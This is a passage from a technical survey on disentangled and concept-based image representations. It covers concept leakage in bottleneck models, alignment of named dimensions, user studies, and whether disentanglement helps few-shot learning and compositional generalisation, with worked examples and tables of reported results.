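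Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but the best size depends on the model. Matryoshka SAEs responded best to the synCOCO edits at 2,048 entries, and the decline was generally milder with DINOv2. The researchers trained these SAEs only on the bird and scene collections. On the birds, two types of SAE produced less accurate reconstructions as the dictionary grew, which suggests overfitting. A dictionary trained on millions of web images, like CFM's, might work well with more entries.

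The method can't judge entries for concepts that nobody labelled, and wrong or rare labels distort the results. For "purple underparts", which few birds have, none of the four most strongly activating images showed the attribute. On the bird photographs, the SAE entries matched the labels much less closely than linear classifiers trained on those labels did, so the embeddings contain attribute information that the SAEs don't isolate.

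### A protocol for builders

A builder can combine these tests as follows:

1. Train the model from several random seeds and report the median and range of each score. The best run shows only that a good code is possible.
2. Score an untrained model with the same number of dimensions and the same labelled images. If the trained model's lead is no larger than the differences between seeds, the score is weak evidence that training separated anything.
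3. Run a statistical test. If every factor has true values, compute D, C and informativeness, then repeat D and C for any pair of factors that tend to occur together. If only some attributes have labels, match groups of dimensions or entries to them, and keep those groups fixed for the next step.
4. Run an intervention test on new images. With a renderer, hold one factor still, as in the FactorVAE score, or change it alone. With photographs, edit one attribute, have a person check the edits, and measure both the matched group and the groups for untouched attributes.

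If a group matches its label but doesn't respond to the edits, the images that activate it most strongly may show what it responds to instead, as the tennis scenes did.

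## Checking that a concept means what its name says

A dimension can depend on a single factor and still mislead the person who names it. Suppose a code for 3D Shapes gives object size its own dimension but stores the eight sizes in a scrambled order. Someone who names that dimension "size" may wrongly expect higher values to mean larger objects.

| Object size | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
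| Value in the code | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

No other factor affects this dimension, so it doesn't lower the FactorVAE score or the mutual information gap. Lowering the value from 5 to 4 produces the largest object, but someone who compares only sizes 0 and 2 sees the value rise from 5 to 7 and wrongly concludes that higher values mean larger objects.

### Names that transfer

In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) call a representation interpretable if a person and a machine can use it to communicate. They imagine a person with a set of knobs, each controlling one factor the person understands, and a display of the numbers in the machine's representation. The person turns the "size" knob, sees which number changes and calls that number "size". The name has transferred if it means the same thing to the person as it does in the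 machine's representation.

They say that a code is aligned with the person's concepts if it meets two conditions:

- Each named number depends on only one factor. If the size stays fixed, changing anything else leaves the "size" number alone.
- As the factor increases, the number always moves in the same direction, apart from noise.

They prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement. The scrambled code meets the first condition but not the second, so a disentangled code isn't necessarily aligned.

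The second condition suits factors whose values have an order, but shapes have no order and hues form a circle. For such cases, Marconato and colleagues match groups of numbers with groups of concepts, and require a reversible mapping between them that a person can follow. Rotating the two coordinates of an object's position would probably be acceptable, but mixing "nose shape" with "sky colour" would not. They suggest user studies to find out which mappings people can follow.

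The person's concepts can also depend on one another. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so changing the temperature should change the machine's numbers for both temperature and colour.

### How "striped" can reveal the species

Leakage breaks the first condition, and concept accuracy doesn't detect this. Suppose a concept bottleneck model has to identify four equally common bird species, with "striped" as its only concept.

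| Species | Striped? | Model's value for "striped" | Rounded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.62 | 1 |
| B | Yes | 0.58 | 1 |
| C | No | 0.12 | 0 |
| D | No | 0.08 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model's concept accuracy is 100%. Species A and B have the same true labels, as do C and D, so a classifier that used only those labels would be right half the time. But a classifier that receives the unrounded values can identify every species, for example by treating anything above 0.60 as species A.

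Suppose a person looks at a bird of species B, confirms that it is striped and sets the value to 1. The model then changes its answer from species B, which is correct, to species A. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a common alternative for models with unbounded scores: setting a corrected score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its usual values. Here the 95th percentile is 0.62, so the answer would still be wrong.

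The difference between 0.62 and 0.58 might only reflect fainter stripes in species B. Even then, a person who reads "striped: yes" doesn't know that the decision depends on how faint the stripes are.

### GlanceNets

Since disentanglement is one of the two conditions for alignment, methods that separate factors might also reduce leakage. *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) tested this with a VAE that has named and unnamed dimensions. Training ties the named dimensions to concept labels, and the classifier uses only these. The unnamed dimensions help to rebuild the image. Each class has its own cluster of codes, and the model rejects an image if its code is far from every cluster or if the decoder rebuilds it badly.

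GlanceNets were better aligned than concept bottleneck models in 13 of 15 comparisons and about as accurate in 14. The comparisons used dSprites, MPI3D and CelebA, with concept labels for between 1% and 100% of the training images. The CelebA tests covered only ten attributes, chosen because the bottleneck models could learn them well.

The alignment score was a linear version of D, the disentanglement part of DCI, and can miss a scrambled order. In the example at the start of this section, a linear predictor explains only about 5% of the variation in size. But if the factors are independent, the predictor still gives weight only to the correct dimension, so D stays at 1. Marconato and colleagues also report how well the predictor fits, which would reveal the problem.

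In the leakage tests, models learned concepts from a narrow set of images, and a classifier then used those concepts for a task they shouldn't help with. In one test, the models learned the concepts "4" and "5" from handwritten digits, and the classifier had to sort the other digits into odd and even. In the other, the models learned the shape, size and rotation of objects near the centre of the image, and the classifier had to judge the position of objects elsewhere. The table shows leakage on a scale where 0% means the classifier did no better than guessing and 100% means perfect accuracy.

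| Model | Odd or even digits | Position of flat shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 28% | 80% |
| GlanceNet without rejection | About 30% | 98% |
| GlanceNet | About 2% | Negligible |

A leakage of 28% corresponds to an accuracy of 64%. The scores in the last row are low because the model gives a random answer for every image it rejects. Without rejection, the disentangling VAE leaked at least as much as the bottleneck model. Rejection wouldn't help with the striped birds, since those photographs resemble the training images.

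### When concepts and factors don't match one to one

GlanceNets pair each concept with one factor. *CoLiDR* argues that this assumption fails on real data, because a concept can combine several factors and several concepts can share one. For example, CelebA has separate labels for black, blonde, wavy and straight hair. Two people with straight hair, one blonde and one dark, share a texture but not a colour, and four independent dimensions can't represent this overlap. The label "attractive" is even harder to represent, because it is subjective and depends on many factors.

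The method in *CoLiDR* first learns factors with a VAE, then builds each concept as a weighted sum of transformed factors. A second network maps the concepts back to the factors, and training penalises any mismatch. The table compares the three kinds of model on photographs.

| Model | Task accuracy, CelebA | Concept error, CelebA | Task accuracy, animals | Concept error, animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
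| Concept bottleneck model | 82.8% | 3.78% | 53.1% | 33% |
| GlanceNet | 81.4% | 3.79% | 51.7% | 44% |
| CoLiDR | 82.8% | 3.75% | 52.1% | 36% |

On CelebA, combining factors made almost no difference to concept error. The difference from GlanceNets was larger on the animal photographs, but the plain bottleneck model did best there. The researchers also ran GlanceNets without the rejection step because they weren't studying leakage. The objection to one-to-one matching is convincing, but these results are only weak evidence for the alternative. *CoLiDR* also assumes that its VAE separates the factors, which unlabelled images can't guarantee, according to the 2019 impossibility theorem.

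### Two measures of leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025; journal version 2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing the model's concept values with the true labels. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) is

CTLᵢ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y)),

where ĉᵢ is the model's value for concept i, cᵢ is the true label and y is the answer to the task. I is mutual information and H is entropy. In the bird example, the species has an entropy of 2 bits. The true label for "striped" carries 1 bit about the species, but the model's value carries all 2, so the score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

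The interconcept leakage score (ICL) measures how much more the model's concepts reveal about each other than the true labels do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Suppose the bird model also has a leak-free concept, "curved beak", that is true of species A and C. The true labels for "striped" and "curved beak" are independent, but the model's value for "striped" reveals the species and therefore whether the beak is curved. The ICL is 1/√(2 × 1) − 0, or 0.71.

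To show why such scores are needed, Parisini and colleagues found pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy and replaced all of each model's concept values with the true ones. The last column shows how far each model's accuracy then fell below that of a classifier trained on the true concepts.

| Data | Weight on concept labels in training | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Shortfall after correction |
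|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | Higher | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 3D Shapes | Lower | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |
| dSprites | Higher | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| dSprites | Lower | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |

The second 3D Shapes model was perfect by both ordinary measures, yet its accuracy fell to about 33% when it received the correct concepts. CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in each pair. Across eight versions of five datasets, the correlation between CTL and the shortfall ranged from 0.49 on skin lesions to 0.84 on 3D Shapes. For an older leakage score, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82.

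CTL measures one concept at a time, so it can miss information spread across several. Suppose a model shifts its values for "striped" and "curved beak" slightly up or down, in the same direction for one species and in opposite directions for another. Neither shift alone carries any information about the species, but the two together identify it.

A shortfall after correction is clear evidence of leakage, but a model without one may still leak. Concept embedding models, for example, compute two vectors from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction only chooses between them. Both vectors can carry information about the species, so the model can leak heavily and still respond well to corrections. Training that includes corrections can make this leakage worse. In two of the five datasets, the vector for the correct answer came to hold more information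 about the task than the other vector.

### Designing against leakage

Parisini and colleagues tested four causes of leakage in concept bottleneck models, and their advice follows from the results.

| Cause | Result | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Training gives concept labels too little weight | Leakage fell as the weight rose, but not to zero | Use CTL and ICL to choose the weight, since too much can harm the task |
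| Concept values can hold more detail than the labels | Unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities | Use probabilities or strict yes-or-no values for yes-or-no concepts |
| The list of concepts is incomplete | Leakage was higher in 14 of 15 comparisons | Check first how well the true concepts predict the answer |
| The classifier is too simple | Leakage was higher in 7 of 9 comparisons | Try more flexible classifiers on the true concepts |

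The check on the true concepts takes little computation because it doesn't involve images. In the bird example, no classifier could get more than half the species right from the true label for "striped" alone, so the list needs another concept. Parisini and colleagues conclude that if no more labels are available, the task doesn't suit this kind of model. A builder can add unnamed dimensions for the missing information, but then has to check that the classifier doesn't rely on them for everything.

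Strict yes-or-no values prevent this kind of leakage but also discard the model's uncertainty. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* instead proposes a minimal concept bottleneck model, which adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each concept's number and penalizes the number's distance from a fixed target, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. All striped birds have the same target. Even if species A and B still differed by 0.04, the noise would limit the best possible guess between them to about 51% accuracy.

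In one test on 3D Shapes, the models had to identify the object's shape, but the only concepts were its colour and size. The dataset contains every combination of factors, so these two concepts reveal nothing about shape, and random guessing is 25% accurate. The leakage columns show what share of the uncertainty about other factors the code removes, beyond what the true concepts explain.

| Model | Leakage about floor and wall colour | Leakage about viewing angle | Accuracy on shape |
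|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 18.1% | 20.6% | 100% |
| Weak penalty | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Medium penalty | 0.2% | 0.0% | 32.2% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.1% |

The ordinary bottleneck model identified every shape, so its values for colour and size must also have carried information about shape. With the weak penalty, measured leakage nearly disappeared, but the values still carried the shape. This didn't affect the score, which covered only the floor, the walls and the viewing angle. A leakage test should therefore also cover the answer to the task, which here was the shape.

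The penalty removed much less leakage on photographs. On the CUB bird photographs, leakage fell from 3.8% to 2.4% at the strongest setting, while accuracy in identifying species fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, leakage fell from 18.5% to 17.6%.

Separation scores are an unreliable substitute for a leakage test. Across the models in this study, the rank correlation between the separation score D and leakage was −0.57 on 3D Shapes and −0.43 on CIFAR-10, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

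### Accurate answers from inaccurate concepts

The 2021 comparison by Kazhdan and colleagues gives another reason not to judge a model's concepts by its task accuracy. The concepts they extracted from a trained classifier were less accurate when the classifier's task didn't depend on them, even though task accuracy was high on all three tasks they tried.

Kazhdan and colleagues also found that VAEs trained on image pairs learned "loud" concepts, which change the image most, much better than other concepts. When they made an object's position vary more than its other properties, the VAE became much less accurate on those other properties, while concept bottleneck models were less affected. How loud a colour concept is depends on which colours it includes. They warn that this could make a model unfair. An average over all concepts could hide the problem, so builders should check each concept's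 accuracy separately.

### Tests with people

None of these measures shows whether a person can use the concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests this by asking users to adjust controls for each dimension of a code until the model's picture matches a target image.

The two 3D Shapes codes from the first section show why this should be easier with a disentangled code. To change the object's colour from 5 to 8, a user of the disentangled code moves one control by 3 steps. A user of the entangled code has to move all six controls, 7 steps in total, and most of the moves leave some other part of the picture wrong until the last one is done.

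*Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024) reports that the study used two synthetic datasets, dSprites and Sinelines, and the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. The study recorded how many users finished, how long they took, how far they moved the controls, how large their errors were and how difficult they found the task. On the synthetic data, Ross and colleagues report that the test distinguished entangled from disentangled models much more reliably than the baseline methods did. It also distinguished between methods on MNIST.

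However, success on this test doesn't require names. With the scrambled size dimension, a user could try all eight values and stop when the picture looked right. To find out whether the user understands the dimension, a researcher would have to ask them to predict the result before showing it.

Kubaty and colleagues tested names more directly in three user studies of CEDAR, their method for rotating embeddings into named coordinates. The first two compared CEDAR's words with those from a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder (SAE). The third compared captions that a language model wrote from different versions of an image's embedding.

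| Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Compare two lists of five words for each of 8 images | Participants tended to prefer CEDAR's lists |
| 22 | Select the relevant words from a mixed set of six for each of 8 images | Participants often chose two or three of CEDAR's three words, but usually none or one of the SAE's |
| 21 | Rate three captions for each of 10 images | CEDAR's captions rated close to those from the full embedding, and far above those from an embedding shortened without the rotation |

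The studies randomised the order of the methods, but they used very few images. In the first study, 23 participants made 184 comparisons, which covered only eight pictures. Participants also judged only whether the words fitted each picture, and didn't predict when a coordinate named "dog" would respond or how changing it would affect the model. The DisParQ study described earlier came closer to testing prediction, because its participants had to find a concept in a new image.

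People may also disagree about what a concept means. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with examples rather than study measurements. The term "intraepithelial" may be essential to a doctor and meaningless to a patient, and a colour-blind person can't see some differences that others can. *CoLiDR* avoids the issue in its CelebA experiments by using only attributes its researchers considered objective.

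When people label a concept differently, a model's accuracy on one person's labels may not hold for another's. Suppose two people agree on whether a bird is striped in 80% of photographs, and a model matches the first person's labels 95% of the time. It then matches the second person's labels only 75% to 85% of the time. A builder can measure this disagreement before training by having several intended users label the same images.

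### Which checks to run first

Interventions come first because they can rule out a model quickly. With a renderer, a builder can extend the previous section's intervention test by varying a factor across its whole range and checking that the matching dimension responds in an order a person could follow. If a classifier uses the concepts, the builder can replace their values with the true ones on new images. If the classifier is then less accurate than one trained on the true concepts, its answers depended on something other than the named concepts.

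A model that passes still needs a leakage test. A first check is to round the concept values, which would reduce accuracy from 100% to 50% in the bird example. A small drop is harder to interpret, because rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty about the concepts. The builder can then train one predictor on the true concepts alone and another on the true concepts plus the model's values. If the second is better at predicting the task's answer or an unlisted factor, the values contain information beyond the true concepts.

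Tests with people take the most effort, so they make sense only for models that have passed the other two tests. Participants can look at an image and its named values, then predict what will happen when one value changes before seeing the result. They can also try to reach a chosen answer or picture in as few changes as possible. As a baseline, some participants can be given the same values with the names shuffled. If they do just as well as the others, the names aren't helping.

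## Testing the benefit for few-shot learning and downstream tasks

A representation can have correctly separated and labelled factors without making later tasks easier to learn. In a 2019 study of unlabelled images, Locatello and colleagues found no reliable reduction in the number of labelled examples needed, but their predictors only had to recover the factor values. Later experiments used harder tasks, such as visual puzzles and images with new combinations of factor values.

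### Visual puzzles

In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) built reasoning puzzles like those in an IQ test. Each puzzle has a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and six possible answers. Between one and three factors stay constant within each row. For example, the walls might be red across the first row and green across the second. If the two pictures in the third row have blue walls, the answer must have blue walls too. Random guessing gets 17% right.

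The researchers trained 360 VAEs on 3D Shapes and a modified version of dSprites, using the methods from the 2019 study. They then trained ten solvers on each VAE's codes, 3,600 in all. A solver is a network that compares the pictures two at a time and scores each possible answer. Each solver was trained for 100,000 steps, with 32 new puzzles at every step.

During the first 20,000 steps, VAEs with higher FactorVAE scores led to more accurate solvers on both datasets. The link was slightly weaker for the DCI disentanglement score and fairly weak for the mutual information gap. By 100,000 steps it had faded for all the scores, and the VAE's reconstruction error predicted accuracy better. This makes sense, because a network that sees enough puzzles can learn to use an entangled code but can't recover details the code has lost.

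These results show faster learning, but not learning from a handful of examples, because the first measurement came after 1,000 steps, or 32,000 puzzles. By 20,000 steps, the total was 640,000 puzzles. The study also compared only VAEs. Those that separate the factors well may differ from the rest in other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that separation caused the faster learning.

### The same puzzles with ordinary codes

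In *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with a second kind of encoder. Alongside 360 VAEs, they trained 360 encoders with BYOL, a self-supervised method that alters each image in two ways and trains the network to give both versions similar codes. BYOL does not encourage the network to separate factors. For each of the 720 encoders, they trained five solvers of the earlier type and five transformers for 10,000 steps.

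The table shows the most accurate encoder of each kind. The separation score, called MED, allows comparisons between codes of different lengths.

| Pictures and solver | VAE accuracy | BYOL accuracy | VAE separation | BYOL separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes, earlier solver | 84.8% | 87.1% | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 3D Shapes, transformer | 87.0% | 88.0% | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| dSprites, earlier solver | 68.7% | 72.2% | 0.29 | 0.13 |
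| dSprites, transformer | 66.4% | 78.1% | 0.29 | 0.13 |

BYOL did at least as well in every comparison, although its representations separated concepts much less. Its lead on 3D Shapes is small relative to the variation among the five solvers behind the 87.1% figure, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.7 points. Its lead with transformers on dSprites is more convincing.

Informativeness, measured by how accurately a linear classifier could predict the factors, was a better predictor of puzzle accuracy than the separation scores were. Among BYOL encoders, greater separation was associated with only slightly better puzzle accuracy, or even with worse accuracy. According to Nai and colleagues, the 2019 puzzle study made informativeness look less important than it was because it underestimated how well linear classifiers could predict the factors from its codes.

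Among VAEs, separation and informativeness tend to rise together. To distinguish their effects, the researchers took each VAE's separation score and subtracted the average score of the five VAEs closest to it in informativeness. A VAE that scored 0.80 when its neighbours averaged 0.72 would get an adjusted score of 0.08. The adjusted scores correlated only mildly with puzzle accuracy, and the remaining benefit appeared only in roughly the first 2,000 steps. Informativeness therefore explains most of the earlier result.

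A linear classifier can work as well on a rotated code as on the original, so this comparison mainly tests whether it helps to give each factor its own dimension. The arrangement of a code may still matter in other ways, because a code that only a large network could decode would also have scored badly on informativeness. Separate dimensions also had little chance to help with these puzzles, because any factor could matter in the next puzzle, the solvers had no bias toward using few dimensions, and even 2,000 training steps used 64,000 puzzles.

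### Predictors that use few dimensions

Separate dimensions matter more to a predictor that can use only a few of them. Suppose a code represents 100 independent, normally distributed factors with equal variance, and a task depends on one of them. In a disentangled code, where each factor has its own coordinate, the predictor needs only one coordinate. If a rotation spreads that factor evenly over all 100 coordinates, each explains 1% of its variance, and any five together explain 5%. A predictor that uses all 100 can still recover the factor, but it has to estimate 100 weights from the available labels.

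This helps explain why, in the simulations described earlier, Lachapelle and colleagues saw a clear advantage for disentangled codes only when labels were scarce and tasks used few of the factors, such as 5%. They also proved that learning many tasks with sparse predictors can produce a disentangled code. Suppose some tasks depend only on an object's size and others only on its brightness. Each task then needs one weight with the correct code, but two with a code rotated by 45 degrees. Training one encoder for all the tasks, while using as few weights as possible, will therefore produce the correct code. This training requires answers to the tasks, but not the values of the factors. If every task depended on both size and brightness, both codes would generally need two weights, and sparsity couldn't distinguish them. The theorem therefore requires that the tasks vary enough in which factors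 they use.

Lachapelle and colleagues tried this approach on 3D Shapes and on miniImageNet, a collection of photographs for testing few-shot learning, where a model must learn new classes from a few labelled examples. It was competitive with existing methods on few-shot benchmarks, although each task used only a fraction of the code's dimensions. This shows that a sparse predictor can work on photographs. The true factors of those photographs are unknown, however, so the results don't show whether the dimensions it used matched factors people would name.

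### New combinations of familiar values

Someone who has seen red cubes and blue spheres can recognise a blue cube. This ability, compositional generalisation, is one of the main reasons for wanting separate factors. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested it in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* by removing some combinations from the training images and checking whether VAEs could reconstruct them. The table shows what they removed from 3D Shapes.

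| Missing from training | Example | Could the models reconstruct it? |
|---|---|---|
| One small set of similar pictures | Cylinders of one size and angle, with particular ranges of floor, wall and object colour | Yes |
| Every picture that combines two values | Oblong objects in half of the colours | No |
| Part of one factor's range | Half of the floor colours | No |

Only the first two tests involve new combinations of familiar values, since the floor colours in the third are new. The models could have passed the first by relying on very similar training pictures. For the second, the training pictures included oblong objects in other colours and the tested colours on other shapes, but the models typically produced a combination from training instead.

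How fully the models separated the factors did not affect which tests they passed, but it did affect how they failed. When the dSprites training images had no squares on the right side, entangled models tended to put a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled models drew a different, familiar shape there. Even a decoder given the true factor values failed to draw the missing combinations.

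Montero and colleagues then tried a task that rewards separating the factors. Each model received two pictures and had to change one factor of the first, such as shape, to match the second. The codes became highly disentangled, scoring 0.96 in one condition, but the models still failed when training had left out every combination of two values.

A decoder can't be the only cause, because predictors that read factors from a code also do poorly on new combinations. In *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023), a small network used β-VAE codes to identify the shapes of objects in 3D Shapes. Its accuracy was 96.3% on randomly chosen test pictures but only 33.0% on new combinations of familiar features, where guessing among the four shapes gives 25%. In *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), Montero, Bowers and colleagues examined whether encoders fail to place new combinations correctly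 in the code. A high separation score on familiar pictures doesn't rule out this failure.

### Why correct factors aren't enough

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a very simple task to examine what goes wrong inside a decoder. The network receives a horizontal position x and a vertical position y and has to draw a blurred spot there. The training data leave out every spot in a central square but include each value of x and y in spots outside it.

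The input was perfectly disentangled, but the networks still failed inside the square, typically drawing several spots instead of one. For a missing spot at (14, 14), a network might combine training pictures with x = 14 and others with y = 14, putting spots above, below and beside the correct place. The researchers found that layers inside the network mixed x and y back together as they turned the two positions into a picture.

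Changing the form of the input didn't solve this. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) had suggested that the poor results with VAEs might be due to using a single number for each factor. In the spot experiment, networks also failed when many numbers represented each position.

Two changes did work. In the first, Liang and colleagues gave each value of x and each value of y its own learned grid, the same size as the picture, and penalised complicated patterns in these grids. The network then learned a vertical stripe for each x and a horizontal stripe for each y. A spot belongs where its two stripes cross, so the network could place it correctly even for pairs of x and y that were missing from its training data. The separate grids weren't enough without the penalties.

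For the second change, the researchers added pictures of single stripes to the training set, each showing the effect of one position alone. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross for a new pair of positions, but adding some pictures of spots taught it to draw just the spot. For pictures N pixels wide, the number of training examples needed grew in proportion to N, compared with roughly N³ for spots alone. Doubling the width would therefore double the number of examples instead of multiplying it by about eight.

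Drawing one spot is much simpler than drawing a scene, and Liang and colleagues don't claim that their methods will work everywhere. For instance, an object's shape and viewing angle together determine its outline, so a network can't draw a picture of each and add them. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) also identifies interactions between factors as a case where highly disentangled models fail, and describes the relationship between disentanglement and compositional generalisation as unclear.

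Keeping the factors apart inside a network can also help with recognition. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image models with labels for the factors. Most did badly on the hardest combinations. The researchers then compared a standard network with two alternatives, one with a separate network for every factor and one that separated only the first layer and the final classifiers. The table shows how often each model identified all the labelled factors of a new combination.

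| Pictures | Standard network | Separate first layers | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (robot arm) | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| I-RAVEN (puzzle pictures) | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| CLEVR | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |

Separating the first layers made the model 6.4% to 16% larger, while using separate networks made it 300% to 600% larger. Both methods need a list of factors and labels for them. Neither guarantees that the model will ignore the other factors, since each classifier can still learn accidental patterns in the training images.

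### Separate directions in vision transformers

A large pretrained model can keep shape and colour apart without storing each in its own dimensions. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) looked for such a separation in vision transformers that had to decide whether two objects had the same shape and colour. They searched for a rotation of the model's internal numbers that put shape in one group of coordinates and colour in another, then replaced one group with values from a different picture. If this changed only the shape, the model's answer should change accordingly.

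These replacements worked well in the early layers of CLIP and DINOv2. The researchers then trained several models on pictures in which each of 16 shapes appeared in only two of 16 colours. Models with cleaner separation were more accurate on new combinations, but they were also more accurate on familiar combinations and on entirely new shapes and colours, so the correlation could reflect these models being better overall.

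A second experiment added two losses to a transformer's training. One made the model store shape and colour in separate halves of its internal representation, and the other encouraged it to process each object before comparing the objects.

| Extra loss | Test pictures with familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Separate shape and colour | 94.6% | 86.1% |
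| Process objects, then compare them | 93.9% | 92.3% |

Separating the factors raised accuracy by about 10 points on new combinations but by 18 on familiar ones. The second loss helped more with new combinations. In a harder task, the model had to decide whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation. Its accuracy on new combinations was barely above chance (54.1%) with the separation loss alone and 77.4% with both losses. Lepori and colleagues conclude that a model can fail either by representing the objects badly or by comparing them badly.

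### When new combinations require orthogonal directions

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask what a representation must look like for simple classifiers to work on every combination of concepts. Their theorem covers a fixed encoder, concepts with two values each, and linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on a standard classification loss. With enough training, such a classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

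The theorem requires more than accurate answers. Classifiers trained on different permitted selections of combinations must also give the same probabilities. With six concepts, a permitted selection could be one reference combination plus six others that each change one concept, or 7 of the 64 combinations. The theorem also covers selections of 33 combinations, just over half. Under these conditions, the code z must be a sum,

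z = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ,

where each part uᵢ depends only on the value of concept i. Changing one concept must also move the code at right angles to the movement for any other concept. The converse holds too, so a code with this structure generalises under the same conditions.

An example with two concepts shows why the right angles matter. A classifier learns to recognise spheres from the first three pictures below and then has to classify the fourth.

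| Picture | Orthogonal code | Skewed code |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Red sphere | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Blue cube | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| Blue sphere, not in training | (1, 2) | (−1, 1) |

Both codes are sums of a part for shape and a part for colour. With the orthogonal code, the boundary furthest from the training pictures gives the rule "the two numbers add up to more than 2". The blue sphere's numbers add up to 3, so the classifier correctly labels it a sphere. With the skewed code, the rule is "the first number is above 0.5", and the classifier mistakes the blue sphere for a cube. The skewed code still contains the information about shape, because the first number plus twice the second is 1 for both spheres and 0 for both cubes, but the classifier doesn't learn that rule from the three training pictures.

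The orthogonal code isn't disentangled in the usual sense, because changing either shape or colour changes both numbers. Rotating it by 45 degrees would give each factor its own dimension without changing the classifier's predictions. Separate directions are therefore enough for this kind of generalisation, though a code still needs at least as many dimensions as there are concepts. This may also help explain why BYOL's codes did well on the puzzles despite their low separation scores, although Nai and colleagues didn't measure the angles between factors.

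Pretrained models only partly have this structure. Uselis and colleagues tested models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on three datasets of rendered scenes, simple shapes and robot-arm pictures. A sum of separate parts explained about 40% to 60% of the relevant variation in the models' representations, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Directions for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 for an untrained network. A cosine similarity of 0 means that two directions are at right angles.

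Models closer to the ideal structure were also more accurate on new combinations of concepts when tested with linear classifiers trained on 10% of the combinations. This result comes from comparing existing models, so it doesn't show that making a code more orthogonal would improve it. The combinations were new to the classifiers, but the pretrained encoders may have been trained on similar pictures. "Requires" in the paper's title applies to the theorem's strict conditions, and a model that doesn't meet them could still generalise well from one particular training set.

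The theorem is consistent with the failures of disentangled VAEs. A code that correctly gives each factor its own dimension already has orthogonal directions, but the theorem assumes this holds for every combination of factor values, including those missing from training. An encoder trained without oblong objects in certain colours may not encode them correctly. The theorem is also about classifiers that take a code as input, while the decoders in the reconstruction and spot experiments had to generate an image from one.

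### A fair test for a builder

A builder who wants to know whether separate dimensions help with a particular task can compare a disentangled code with a rotated copy of itself. The two contain exactly the same information, which avoids the main difficulty in the puzzle studies. The test could work as follows:

1. Scale every dimension of the code to the same variance, then make several copies with random rotations. A linear predictor that penalises the sum of squared weights should do equally well on all of them, so any clear difference points to an error in the set-up.
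2. Add the code of a strong pretrained model, such as DINOv2. Train linear classifiers with plenty of labels to see how well each code reveals the factors. If the pretrained code reveals more, a better result with few labels may come from that information and not from how the code arranges it.
3. Train predictors for the actual task with 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 labels, and repeat each size with many random selections of images. Try both a sparse predictor and an ordinary one on every code, and use only the available labels to choose their settings.
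4. Test on randomly chosen images and, separately, on new combinations. For the second test, leave out every picture that combines certain values, such as all large red objects. Removing them only from the predictor's training tests the predictor. Removing them from the encoder's training as well tests the whole system, but this is rarely possible for a pretrained model.
5. Count any labels used to train or choose the disentangled encoder. If it needed 1,000 labels and the pretrained model needed none, give the pretrained model's predictor 1,000 extra labels in one comparison. If the code will serve many tasks, divide that cost among them.

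If the original disentangled code beats its rotated copies when a sparse predictor is trained on few labels, separate dimensions are helping. If the pretrained code is more accurate than all of them, it is the better choice for prediction, and there would need to be another reason to keep the disentangled code, such as letting a person inspect and correct the factors.
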